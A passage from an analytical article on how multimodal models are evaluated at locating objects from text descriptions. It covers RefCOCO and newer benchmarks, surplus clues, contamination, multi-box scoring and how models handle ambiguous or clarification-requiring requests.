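Scores on the RefCOCO family have since risen above 90%. The developer's own results on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B* page average 90.9% for Qwen3.5-27B, 92.3% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and 92.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. The highest of the seven developer-reported averages on LLM Stats' *RefCOCO-avg leaderboard* is 93.5%, for Qwen3.6-Plus. These models date from early 2026, and Alibaba (2026) released a stronger one, Qwen3.8-Max, in August.

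Specialized systems have reached similar levels. *DeCo* (2026) reports an average of 92.0% for the 14-billion-parameter Text4Seg++, with scores ranging from 86.1% on the testB part of RefCOCO+ to 96.2% on the testA part of RefCOCO. Labelling errors make differences of about one percentage point between such systems hard to interpret.

High scores may also reflect familiarity with the data. *CoLA* (2026) follows the usual practice of training a model on the training part of each RefCOCO set and testing it on the rest. This is legitimate because the test items are new to the model, but the same procedure produced both parts, so the model can learn which objects the players tended to choose, what phrases they used and how the annotators drew boxes. Learning these habits helps on RefCOCO but may not help on other data.

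The problem is more serious if the test items themselves were in the training data. Developers train multimodal models on huge collections of images, and the COCO photographs have been public for years. A model that trained on a test photograph with its object labels would have practiced drawing those boxes. If it had also seen the test expressions, it could recall the answers. Evaluators can't distinguish either case from real skill by the score alone.

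Test builders can reduce the risk by using other images. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RefBench-PRO*, chose a different source of photographs partly for this reason (this is a different team from the one behind *GAVEL*). Their results suggest that the choice of test matters a great deal:

| Model | RefCOCO family | Ref-L4 | RefBench-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO L | 86.6% | 41.8% | 37.6% |
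| VLM-R1-3B | 86.2% | 82.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.7% | 81.2% | 57.6% |

RefBench-PRO uses a stricter score, so models can be compared within each column but not directly across columns. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free text, matches the two multimodal models on the RefCOCO family but falls about 40 points behind them on Ref-L4. This may be due to familiarity with RefCOCO-style data, or because a detector can handle "giraffe on left" but not a 24-word description.

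### Why a longer description can be easier

Longer expressions can make a test easier. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ref-Adv*, found that a Qwen model's accuracy on the RefCOCO family was sometimes higher for longer expressions. They attribute this to surplus clues, which let a model find the target by matching only part of the description.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an image has K distractors, and each clue in the expression has a probability p of also fitting any one of them, independently of the other clues. After a model has checked m clues, the probability that only the target is left is

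(1 − pᵐ)ᴷ

With p = 1/2, this gives:

| Clues checked | One distractor | Four distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 88% | 59% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% |

If an expression has eight clues and the image has one distractor, a model can usually find the target from any three clues. It can therefore rely on the three it handles best, such as colours, and skip a difficult spatial relation. If an expression has only two clues and both are necessary, the model can't skip either. These numbers are only illustrative because real clues aren't independent.

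Ovis2.5-9B scored 90.3% on the version of Ref-L4 that Gao and colleagues tested, almost the same as its 90.1% average on the RefCOCO family. Ref-L4's expressions are several times longer, and it also differs in ways that should make it harder, such as having more categories. The similar scores therefore fit the idea that extra words help a model somewhat.

If a test is full of descriptions in which one part is enough to identify the object, it can't show whether the model would have understood the rest. Using only part of a description isn't a fault in itself. A person who hears "the white mug with the chipped rim, left of the laptop" may reach for the mug before the end of the sentence.

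### Pairs of similar objects

Dong and colleagues built their own test to leave as few surplus clues as possible. It has the same name as the 2020 test, Ref-Adv, but different items and a different method. It mainly relies on hard distractors, which are objects of the target's category that fit part of the expression but not all of it. For "the white mug left of the laptop", the hard distractors are the blue mug, which is on the left, and the three other white mugs.

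The images come from the validation and test parts of COCO and of Open Images, another large public collection. Each has at least three objects of the target's category. The team produced most of the expressions in four steps:

1. A program puts a number on each object of the chosen category.
2. GPT-4o picks the two most similar objects, which form group A, and puts the others in group B. It suggests two differences between the groups and four differences between the two objects in group A, two of them easy to notice and two not.
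3. GPT-4o writes four expressions for the target. Each uses one difference between the groups and one difference within the pair.
4. Three people check each expression.

In the desk scene, GPT-4o might assign the white and blue mugs on the left to group A and the three mugs on the right to group B. "Left of the laptop" separates the groups, and "white" distinguishes the target from the blue mug. The third step can also produce an expression with negation, such as "the mug left of the laptop that isn't blue". Explicit negation appears in 21% of the expressions in Ref-Adv (2026), compared with 1% in RefCOCO.

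The team first asked GPT-4o for a finished expression in one step, but it kept adding unnecessary details. Listing the differences first and then allowing only two in each expression mostly prevents this.

The procedure doesn't completely prevent surplus words. The difference within the pair is always needed, because two objects would fit without it, but the difference between the groups may not be. If the three mugs on the right were blue, "white" alone would identify the target, and "left of the laptop" would be surplus. The procedure would still allow the full expression, because the blue mug on the left is a valid hard distractor.

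In the fourth step, each checker first tries to find the object in the original image, without the numbers. The checker then sees the correct box and can reconsider. Finally, the checker decides whether the expression is correct and unambiguous and whether the image contains a hard distractor. The team keeps an item only if all three checkers agree. 18.7% of GPT-4o's expressions passed, which suggests that the test would have contained many errors without human checking.

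The finished test has 5,000 targets in 2,833 images, with expressions averaging 11.5 words. GPT-4o generated about 4,000 of the expressions, and people wrote the rest.

### Three ways to damage an expression

Dong and colleagues then altered the expressions in three ways, to compare how much models depend on them in Ref-Adv (2026) and in the RefCOCO family. The first replaces every expression with "the one". The second puts the words in random order, so that "a red ball with yellow stripes" might become "with yellow red ball stripes a". In the third, a language model lists the clues in the expression, a program deletes one at random, and the language model rewrites what is left. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

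| Expression | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| "The one" | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 21.4% |
| Words shuffled | 82.8% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| One clue deleted | 88.0% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 51.9% |

The same loss in points matters more to a model that started with a lower score. The next table therefore gives each loss in points, followed by the share of the original score that it represents:

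| Change | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The one" | 57.6 (62%) | 49.5 (56%) | 51.6 (57%) | 36.9 (63%) |
| Words shuffled | 9.9 (11%) | 10.7 (12%) | 14.6 (16%) | 16.8 (29%) |
| One clue deleted | 4.7 (5%) | 5.3 (6%) | 4.6 (5%) | 6.4 (11%) |

Dong and colleagues treat a high score when "the one" replaces the description as a sign of bias, which a model might pick up if its training data came from the same source as the test. By that standard, Ref-Adv (2026) looks better than the other sets, since Qwen found 21.4% of the targets in Ref-Adv (2026) this way and at least 35% in each of the others. But Qwen kept 37% of its original score on Ref-Adv (2026), almost the same as the 38% it kept on RefCOCO. A second model, InternVL-3-14B, kept 44% on Ref-Adv (2026) and 39% on RefCOCO.

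The number of candidates may explain most of the difference. RefCOCOg images have 1.64 distractors on average, so a model that picked at random among objects of the right category would be correct at least 38% of the time. Qwen scored 38.3%. The results for a public subset of Ref-Adv (2026) imply that 698 of its 1,142 items have two or three distractors, 315 have four to six, and 129 have seven or more. Random picks of the same kind would succeed on 19% to 27% of those items, and Qwen scored 21.4% on the full test.

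This is slightly reassuring, because it gives no sign that the model remembered which objects were targets. But "the one" is a poor test of memory, because RefCOCO's validation and test sets have about 2.5 targets per image and the phrase doesn't indicate which to choose. A model that had memorized "giraffe on left" along with its box couldn't use that memory here.

**Shuffled words.** The tests differ most clearly when the words are shuffled. On RefCOCO, the original expressions raise Qwen's score by 57.6 points over its baseline score with "the one", and the shuffled ones raise it by 47.7, or 83% as much. The figure is 78% on RefCOCO+, 72% on RefCOCOg and 54% on Ref-Adv (2026). So word order matters much more in Ref-Adv (2026), though the shuffled words still provide about half of the benefit. Qwen may also have reconstructed the original order of some expressions, as people probably did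 in the 2020 study.

If every clue in a description were necessary to identify the object, deleting one would leave at least two objects that fit, and a model with no reason to prefer any of them would be right at most half the time. With clues deleted, Qwen still scored 88.0% on RefCOCO, so most of those clues must have been unnecessary. On Ref-Adv (2026) it scored 51.9%, close to the score expected if the clues were necessary and the model had narrowed the choice to two objects.

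The fall of only 6.4 points on Ref-Adv (2026) could therefore have two explanations. Some of the deleted clues may have been unnecessary, as with the mugs on the right that happen to be blue. Or Qwen may have made poor use of the clues, so deleting them would do little harm.

### Why scores are lower on Ref-Adv (2026)

Qwen2.5-VL-72B averages 90.5% on the three RefCOCO sets and scores 58.3% on Ref-Adv (2026), even with step-by-step reasoning. Other models have similar scores on the new test:

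| Model | Direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, choosing from numbered marks | 52.3% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.9% | 59.1% |
| InternVL-3-78B | 54.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.3% | 49.1% |

GPT-4o had an easier task than the others. A separate segmentation program marked the objects, and GPT-4o only had to give a number.

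Of the 13 models that answered directly, 12 scored between 49% and 55%. A model that always narrowed the choice to the two similar objects and guessed between them would score 50%. Dong and colleagues observe that models often choose the hard distractor. Many models therefore plausibly use the clue that narrows the choice to the pair but fail on the clue that distinguishes the two objects. But a model that interpreted half of the expressions fully and failed completely on the rest would have the same average.

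The average number of distractors is almost the same in Ref-Adv (2026) and RefCOCO, at 4.01 and 3.99, but they are spread differently. Most RefCOCO items have only one, and a few crowded scenes raise the average, whereas every item in Ref-Adv (2026) has at least two. An uneven spread can make guessing easier even when the average is the same. For example, if seven images in ten had one distractor and the other three had eleven, the average would be 4 and random guessing within the category would succeed 38% of the time. If every image had four, guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

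Even so, the extra distractors can't account for most of the drop in scores. Qwen3.5-397B, the best model on the public subset at 68.0%, scored only 70.1% on items with two or three distractors. It scored 67.9% with four to six and 56.6% with seven or more, though the last figure rests on 129 items and could be off by 8 or 9 points. On the full test, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored less than 3 points lower on images with seven or more distractors than it did overall. The partial matches and the wording probably matter more.

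Other differences may contribute. The smallest targets in Ref-Adv (2026) are about 30 pixels across, compared with about 105 in RefCOCO, and models have had less chance to train on expressions like these. There is no human score to compare with the models' results. The checkers saw the correct answer before giving their verdicts, so their agreement shows that the expressions are valid but doesn't show that people find them easy.

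Step-by-step reasoning helps most of the larger models, and it helps more when a model has been specially trained for it. Dong and colleagues tested the Qwen3-VL family on the public subset in three ways:

| Model | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41.9% | 42.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.2% | 52.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.4% | 59.0% | 65.6% |
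| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57.3% | 59.3% | 67.1% |

The 4B model trained to reason did as well as the 235B model that answered directly. Reasoning would be unlikely to help this much if the models' main problem were that they couldn't see the relevant details, so a good part of the difficulty seems to lie in combining the clues. On the RefCOCO family, by contrast, Dong and colleagues say that reasoning brings little benefit and can hurt performance, as one would expect if a model can find most targets without combining many clues.

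In the newest model family tested, larger size no longer improves scores much. Qwen3.5-27B scored 67.3% on the subset, less than a percentage point below the 397B model, and with 1,142 items a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Scores on the subset can't be compared directly with scores on the full test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49.3% on the full test and 39.3% on the subset when it answered directly. Reasoning raised the 72B model's score by 4.2 points on the full test but lowered it by 1.6 on the subset. Qwen3.5-397B scored 68.0% on the subset, so the fair comparison is with the 52.4% that Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored there with reasoning, an improvement of about 16 points.

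Scores also depend on the set-up. *FORUM* (2026) describes a method that compares boxes from several models, with Qwen3.5-27B supplying the main box in one arrangement. Variants of the method scored only about 55% on the same subset, well below the 67.3% that Dong and colleagues report for Qwen3.5-27B alone.

### Scores by kind of clue

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which parts of a description cause trouble. Gao and colleagues designed RefBench-PRO to separate them. It has 1,000 expressions for each of five kinds of clue, and another 1,000 that describe something absent from the image. The five kinds with a target are:

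- **Attribute:** a visible property, as in "the blue mug".
- **Position:** a place relative to a different kind of object, as in "the mug left of the laptop".
- **Interaction:** a comparison with objects of the same category, as in "the mug nearest the blue one".
- **Relation:** a combination of several objects, as in "the white mug beside the blue one, on the side of the laptop away from the lamp".
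- **Commonsense:** a description by use or context that doesn't name the object, as in "something to drink from".

Qwen2.5-VL-72B described the objects in each image, Grounding DINO drew boxes for them, and Qwen then checked the boxes and wrote the expressions. Ten people corrected the result. The scores below are mAcc, so they are lower than Acc@0.5 would be:

| Kind of clue | Target's average share of the image | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5 |
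|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 10.8% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 29.2% |
| Position | 8.3% | 76.1% | 69.1% | 25.5% |
| Interaction | 9.4% | 67.3% | 69.4% | 27.0% |
| Relation | 6.2% | 68.9% | 61.6% | 26.2% |
| Commonsense | 6.1% | 68.3% | 64.8% | 22.9% |

Across the models, accuracy was 6 points lower on average for relation and commonsense expressions than for the other three kinds (attribute, position and interaction). Gao and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining perception with reasoning, but the relation and commonsense targets are also smaller, which could account for some of the gap. Within the other three kinds, accuracy fell by about 26% from the largest targets to the smallest, by 21% as distractors increased, and by 11% as expressions mentioned more intermediate objects.

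GPT-5 scores low on every kind of clue, and its scores vary by only about 6 points across them. This looks more like general trouble drawing precise boxes than trouble understanding particular descriptions, and GPT-5 also drew loose boxes in *GAVEL*. Qwen2.5-VL-72B may have had an advantage because it wrote the expressions, but the smaller, newer Qwen3-VL-8B still did better overall.

*Mixture-of-Thought-Tokens* (2026) later reported a similar gap. Qwen3.5-27B averages 67.6% on attribute, position and interaction clues, and 61.9% on relation and commonsense clues. Its average over all five kinds, 65.3%, is below the 71.4% that Gao and colleagues report for the older Qwen3-VL-8B. The two studies probably used different prompts or settings, so the gap between kinds of clue within each study is more informative than the difference between the models.

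Gao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on expressions from the pipeline that produced RefBench-PRO. Its average on the test's five kinds of clue rose from 57.6% to 69.4%, while its average on the RefCOCO family rose only from 86.7% to 88.8%. The RefCOCO sets may be too easy to show most of the improvement. But the training data had the same style of expression and kind of boxes as RefBench-PRO, so some of the larger gain probably came from familiarity with the test, much as earlier systems gained from training on RefCOCO.

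## Descriptions that fit more than one object

The standard REC test has one correct box for each expression. But people also use descriptions that cover several objects, or that leave a listener unsure which object is meant. Testing these requires a way to score several boxes together, and the results show that a model can be good at finding one object but poor at noticing that several fit.

### Three expressions for one desk

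"The white mugs" refers to four objects on the example desk, so a complete response has four boxes.

In a photograph of four white mugs, "the white mug" fits all four, though the speaker means only one. Neither the words nor the image shows which one, so better visual perception would not help a model identify it.

"The mug left of the laptop" fits both the white mug and the blue one, but the white mug is the likelier target if the speaker was being cooperative. To pick out the blue mug, the speaker could have said "the blue mug", which is shorter and fits only one object. "The white mug" wouldn't have been enough to identify the white one, so the speaker had a reason to mention the laptop.

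Bayes' rule can quantify this guess. Suppose people who want the white mug use this phrase 20% of the time, and people who want the blue one use it 5% of the time. If both mugs are equally likely targets beforehand, the probability that the speaker means the white one is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. These percentages are invented, but any similar gap would favour the white mug.

The guess is reliable only if the speaker considered the alternatives. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites evidence that current multimodal models often don't do this when they are the speaker. Their descriptions tend to include unnecessary details and still fail to single out the object.

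If an image contains four white mugs but the test accepts only one box, a model that understands "the white mug" perfectly still has to guess which one is meant, so neither a pass nor a miss is strong evidence of how well it understands the phrase.

Benchmark builders try to exclude ambiguous expressions by requiring that each one fit only one object. For Ref-Adv (2026), three checkers had to agree that an expression was unambiguous. This makes box scores easier to interpret, but the test then doesn't measure how a model handles an unclear request. Many systems also assume that only one object fits. *CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026), a study of robots that ask questions, notes that REC methods mostly look for a single best match.

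### Scoring a set of boxes

When a response can have several boxes, the scoring program has to work out which predicted box goes with which correct one. Inadumi, Sangmyeong and Yoshino (2026), in *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding*, do this in four steps:

1. Calculate the IoU of every predicted box with every correct box.
2. Pair predicted boxes with correct boxes, one to one, to get as many pairs as possible with an IoU of at least 0.5. A standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing.
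3. Count the pairs (TP), the predicted boxes left over (FP) and the correct boxes left over (FN).
4. Calculate precision, recall and F1:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a correct box, and recall is the share of correct boxes that the model found. Predicted and correct boxes are matched one to one, so two predicted boxes around the same mug count as only one match.

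Suppose the expression is "the white mugs", the image contains four of them, and a model returns two boxes. If both boxes are around white mugs, there are two true positives, no false positives and two false negatives, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. If one of the boxes is around the blue mug instead, precision falls to 0.5, recall to 0.25 and F1 to 0.33.

| Boxes returned for "the white mugs" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
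|---|---|---|---|
| One white mug | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Two white mugs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One white mug and the blue mug | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Three white mugs | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| All five mugs | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| All four white mugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A model that ignored the word "white" and returned all five mugs would have an F1 of 0.89, higher than a model that returned three of the four white mugs and nothing else. When most objects of the right category fit the description, F1 is therefore a weak test of whether a model used the full description.

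A stricter measure counts an item as correct only if its F1 is 1, which means that every target has a matching box and there are no extra boxes. Only the last row of the table would count as correct. *GREx* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for gRefCOCO, an extension of RefCOCO with 259,859 expressions. About 90,000 of these refer to several objects, such as "everyone except the kid in white", and about 35,000 fit nothing in the image.

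Counting an item as correct only when every box is right is demanding when there are many targets. If a system gets each of four boxes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right only 66% of the time. In one failure that Ding and colleagues describe, their system found all three targets and returned three boxes, but only one reached an IoU of 0.5, so the item scored zero. A system that always returns one box scores zero on every expression with several targets.

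Older REC systems often passed 85% on collections like RefCOCO but did much worse on gRefCOCO. MDETR, a detector from 2021, got 42.7% on the validation set after Ding and colleagues adapted it to return several boxes. Their own system got 61.9% on the same set and between 45% and 50% on the two test sets. Much of its score depended on a component that predicts how many boxes to return. When they replaced this with one that predicts only whether there is any target, the score fell to 37.6%.

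The expressions in gRefCOCO are plural but not ambiguous. One person chose a group of objects and described it, and another had to select the same group from the description alone. If two attempts failed, the team discarded the expression. In an image with several white mugs, "the white mugs" could pass this check, but "the white mug" would probably fail.

### Candidates that narrow during a conversation

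Inadumi and colleagues' benchmark, CandVG, appeared in October 2026 and uses an existing collection of conversations between people about photographs. Each conversation starts with an ambiguous request, such as "Can you pass me the drink?", and continues with questions and answers that usually narrow it down to one object.

CandVG tests a model after each turn of a dialogue, and the model has to box every object that the original request could still mean. For example, "Can you pass me the white mug?" might fit four mugs on the desk. If the listener asks whether the mug is right of the laptop and the speaker says yes, three remain. If the listener then asks whether it is the one with the chipped rim and the speaker says yes again, only one remains.

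The benchmark has 1,249 conversations and 4,833 test items, one for each turn. In 2,549 items, a single object remains, and the score is Acc@0.5 for the first box the model returns. In the other 2,284 items, two to fifteen candidates remain, and the score is F1 averaged over items.

Annotators agreed well on which objects were still possible. Two pairs of annotators each labelled 180 conversations independently, with an F1 agreement of 0.943 for one pair and 0.935 for the other. On items with one object left, the pairs agreed 96% and 97% of the time. The annotation tool displayed the original collection's boxes for the first request, which may have raised the agreement somewhat, though annotators were free to choose other objects.

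Inadumi and colleagues tested 18 models without training them for the task. The prompt explicitly told the models to "include all plausible referents". These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy, one object left | Precision, several left | Recall, several left | F1, several left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 74.6% | 0.776 | 0.268 | 0.382 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.2% | 0.622 | 0.538 | 0.542 |
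| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.2% | 0.772 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.5% | 0.816 | 0.413 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.9% | 0.838 | 0.326 | 0.441 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 0.789 | 0.617 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.0% | 0.819 | 0.599 | 0.649 |

Of the 18 models, Qwen3.5-27B did best both when one object was left and on RefCOCOg, where it scored 91.7%. But its F1 on items with several candidates was 0.441, lower than that of the 4B model in the same family. The two versions of GPT-5.6 had the highest F1, at 0.649. They may have had an advantage because they ran with medium reasoning and could write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 512 for the open models.

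The low F1 scores come mainly from low recall. Most of the boxes that Qwen3.5-27B returned were right, but it found only about a third of the candidates. Returning exactly one correct box for an item with n candidates gives an F1 of 2/(n + 1). A model that did this for every item would average about 0.47 on CandVG. Twelve of the 18 models, including Qwen3.5-27B, scored lower than that.

The F1 of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.565 when two objects fit the description to 0.249 when seven or more did, which is close to what a model would get by returning one or two boxes however many objects fit. GPT-5.6 Terra scored about 0.65 in both cases.

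### Why models leave candidates out

One possible cause is early commitment, in which a model settles on one or two objects while the request could still refer to others. Inadumi and colleagues followed 1,234 conversations through their first three turns and found that Qwen3.5-27B returned too few boxes from the start. Its high accuracy at the end therefore doesn't show that it had narrowed down a full list of candidates. It had already left out 78% of the candidates that the next turn ruled out, and it removed only 20% when that turn ruled them out. GPT-5.6 Luna had already left out 43% and removed 45% at the right time.

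When Qwen3.5-27B received only the opening request, its first box was around the eventual target in 34.0% of conversations. This rose to 79.1% when the model received just enough of the conversation to identify the object.

Qwen3-VL-4B had the opposite problem. It kept more candidates at first but didn't drop them as the conversation went on. When only one object was left, it still returned two or more boxes 74% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The accuracy score partly hides this because only the first box counts toward it.

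Another possible cause is that the models have trouble finding all the objects. To test this, Inadumi and colleagues added the correct candidate boxes to the prompt and asked the open models to choose from them. The F1 of InternVL3.5-38B rose from 0.382 to 0.744, so finding the objects or drawing their boxes was probably a large part of its difficulty. Qwen3.5-27B improved less, from 0.441 to 0.601. Its recall was only 0.491, so it left out about half of the correct boxes even though it had all their coordinates. Qwen3-VL-4B's recall fell from 0.538 to 0.470.

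More explicit instructions helped the larger models a little. One version told the model to identify the kind of object, list every candidate and then remove those the conversation contradicted. This raised recall by 0.04 to 0.10 for the three largest open models, which would bring Qwen3.5-27B to about 0.41, but had mixed effects on the smaller ones.

Models leave out objects even when the expression is clearly plural, not only when it is ambiguous. On a sample of gRefCOCO expressions with several targets, Qwen3.5-27B had an F1 of 0.497, while GPT-5.6 Terra had 0.763. A tendency to return one box could explain low scores on both tests. Training on data like RefCOCO, where one box is always enough, would naturally produce this tendency, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

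### Ambiguous questions

The same problem arises in question answering, where it is harder to notice. If someone asks "What colour is the mug?" about the desk, a model can answer "white" without giving any sign that there are five mugs.

Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RACQUET*, wrote 500 questions of this kind about COCO photographs. Each asks about "the" bus or "the" person when the image shows several, and the team avoided photographs in which one of them clearly stands out. They sorted the answers into three groups, which would look like this for the mugs:

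- **Explicit:** "Which mug do you mean?" or "Four are white and one is blue."
- **Implicit:** "The mug nearest the lamp is white." This assumes one mug but identifies it, so the user can notice a misunderstanding.
- **High risk:** "The mug is white."

Four people each answered 25 of the questions, and 91% of their answers explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity, about half by asking which object was meant and half by listing several. GPT-4o, the best model on this measure, gave explicit answers 43.3% of the time. Two older open models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, gave high-risk answers more than 79% of the time. When models acknowledged the ambiguity, they listed several objects rather than asking which one the user meant.

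A box is most like an implicit answer because it selects one mug, but the user can see which one. Asking for a location therefore has an advantage even when the request is unclear, provided that a person looks at the box before anything depends on it.

When Testoni and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o mentioned several possible objects in 69% of its responses, but none of the three models tested this way gave an explicit final answer more than 16.1% of the time. The models therefore often failed at producing the final answer, after they had already identified the other objects.

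When a model described only one object, that object was the largest or the most central one in 76% to 78% of answers, compared with 45% to 52% for a random choice.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but later tests gave similar results. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQuA*, sorted 3,600 test questions into four equal groups by the response they call for:

- Answer directly, because the question is clear.
- Work out the object from context, as when someone asks "What toppings are on this?" about a photograph dominated by a hot dog.
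- List the answers, because there are only two or three possible objects.
- Ask, because there are too many to list.

GPT-5 listed the possible answers in 0.3% of the cases that called for it, and asked for clarification in 0.8% of the cases that called for that. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 4.4% and 0.9%. Both models also scored very low on questions that context resolves, but this is less worrying because people answer those questions directly too, and the scoring seems to require that the answer show how the model identified the object.

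Describing the four strategies in the prompt raised GPT-5 to only 10.7% for listing and 4.8% for asking, but a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached 82% and 86% after training on similar examples. The task therefore doesn't require a large model.

Whether to list or ask is partly subjective. Jang and Kim had three people choose a strategy for each of 200 questions. The majority agreed with the intended strategy on 98 of the 100 questions that call for a direct answer, but on only 32 of the 50 that call for listing and 32 of the 50 that call for asking. It therefore makes little sense to aim for a score of 100%, but this disagreement can't explain why GPT-5 scored below 1%.

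### Guessing what the speaker meant

A good listener can work out which mug a speaker means by "the mug left of the laptop" even when more than one fits, so a model that always listed every match would handle the phrase badly. Researchers study this ability with reference games, in which a speaker describes one of a few items and a listener has to choose it.

Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, gave models the dialogues from two such games between people. The items were three colour patches in one game and three grids of nine coloured squares in the other, so a random choice would be right a third of the time.

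| Listener | Colour patches | Colour grids |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 87.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.0% | 45.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 80.3% | 37.9% |

In one round with the patches, the speaker said "orange". The word could also apply to another patch, but most speakers would have called that one red. The human listener and Qwen2-VL-72B chose correctly, while all four LLaVA models chose the redder patch.

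However, many descriptions in the game fit only one patch, and Junker and colleagues did not score these separately from those that fit several, so the 87.5% doesn't measure this kind of reasoning. The grids were harder for a different reason. Speakers often described a square inside the grid, as in "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue", and every model in the example chose the grid on the right instead of the one with that square.

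The people in these games also had an advantage because they could ask the speaker for more information, whereas the models only read the finished conversation. Earlier conversation can also matter because players who describe the same items repeatedly develop their own names for them. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and Boyce, 2025) tested people and models on games of this kind. Without the relevant earlier rounds, the models beat chance but did much worse than people.

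A model's wrong guess about what a speaker meant can also look like understanding. In another part of their study, Testoni and colleagues used generated images of two equally prominent people. When asked "What is the person wearing?", GPT-4o described both people in nearly every case. When the question included an adjective that could not be judged from the image, as in "What is the assertive person wearing?", it usually described only one, most often the person who fitted a social stereotype. The adjective seems to have worked as a clue to which person the speaker meant, like "orange" in the colour game, although here it could not distinguish between the two people.

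### When to commit, list or ask

Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of the most likely candidate, c the cost of choosing the wrong object, and q the cost of asking a question. Committing has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, so asking is better when

q < (1 − p)c

For "the white mug", the chance p that a guess is right is 1/4, so asking is worthwhile if it is less than three quarters as bad as a mistake. For "the mug left of the laptop", p is 4/5, so asking has to be less than a fifth as bad. How bad a mistake is depends on the task. A box on a screen is easy to correct, so a program that highlights objects can often guess. A robot about to pour coffee into one of the mugs should usually ask.

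Listing every matching object makes sense when the user can choose from the list quickly. If a description fits four white mugs, a program could highlight them all and let the user tap one, which might be faster than a conversation. In a crowd of thirty people, it would be better to ask the user which person they mean.

The rule relies on the reply to resolve the ambiguity, which it usually but not always does. Jang and Kim tested their two trained models on 100 questions that call for clarification, giving them a single hint about the intended object. The models answered 80% and 73% of the questions correctly.

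A model that asks too often is also a problem. If the user says "the blue mug" and there is only one, asking which mug they mean wastes their time. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with about 8 billion parameters each, which almost never asked for clarification by default. They told the models to ask or list the possibilities when a question was ambiguous, and also adjusted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with doing so. The models then asked or listed possibilities on 86.4% of the ambiguous questions, but also on 66.3% of the clear ones.

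To address this, Riedler and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide first whether a question was ambiguous, then used its output to push the models towards or away from asking or listing. The rate of asking or listing fell to 17.0% on clear questions and remained fairly high, at 73.6%, on ambiguous ones. The share of all questions that the models handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%.

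A model can choose the right kind of response and still get the content wrong. A person checked 50 responses from each model to ambiguous questions that called for a list. Of each model's 50, between 26 and 31 described several objects accurately, and another 9 to 16 described several objects but made factual errors. Asking for a box around each listed object would make some of these errors easier to detect.

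In *CLUE*, Abrini and Chetouani (2026) applied a similar two-part design to robots. They point out that a model trained only on clarification dialogues may learn to ask a question every time, because every dialogue in its training data contains one. Their system therefore has a separate detector that identifies ambiguity from how the model's attention is spread over the image. For "the apple" in a scene with two apples, the attention has two peaks, and for "the red apple" it has one.

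The detector identified ambiguous instructions with an F1 of 0.846 on a test set of mostly simulated scenes and 0.765 on 200 instructions for real photographs. The second score is less impressive than it sounds, because a model would score 0.667 by calling every instruction ambiguous, just as it would on POPE by always answering "yes". Gemma 3 4B, one of the models in the comparison, called every instruction ambiguous. Accuracy is a better measure of the improvement, at 73.2% for the detector and 50% for Gemma.

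Abrini and Chetouani also tested whether their system could find the object after the conversation ended. It drew a correct box for 75.7% of the targets, compared with 71.2% for TiO, an earlier system. The model received all the questions and answers in advance, so the score measures how well it used a clarification, not whether it would have asked for one.

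## Descriptions that fit nothing in the picture

Every item in the standard REC test has a target, so returning no box is always wrong, while even a random box might overlap the right object. Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, point out that ordinary REC training rewards models in the same way. They give the example of a robot looking for an object that has moved out of its field of view, where the right response is to refuse by returning no box.

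The best strategy changes once some descriptions fit nothing. Let e be the probability that the described object is in the image, and h the probability that the model's box is correct if it is. Drawing a box then scores eh on average, and refusing scores 1 − e, so drawing a box is better when

e > 1 / (1 + h)

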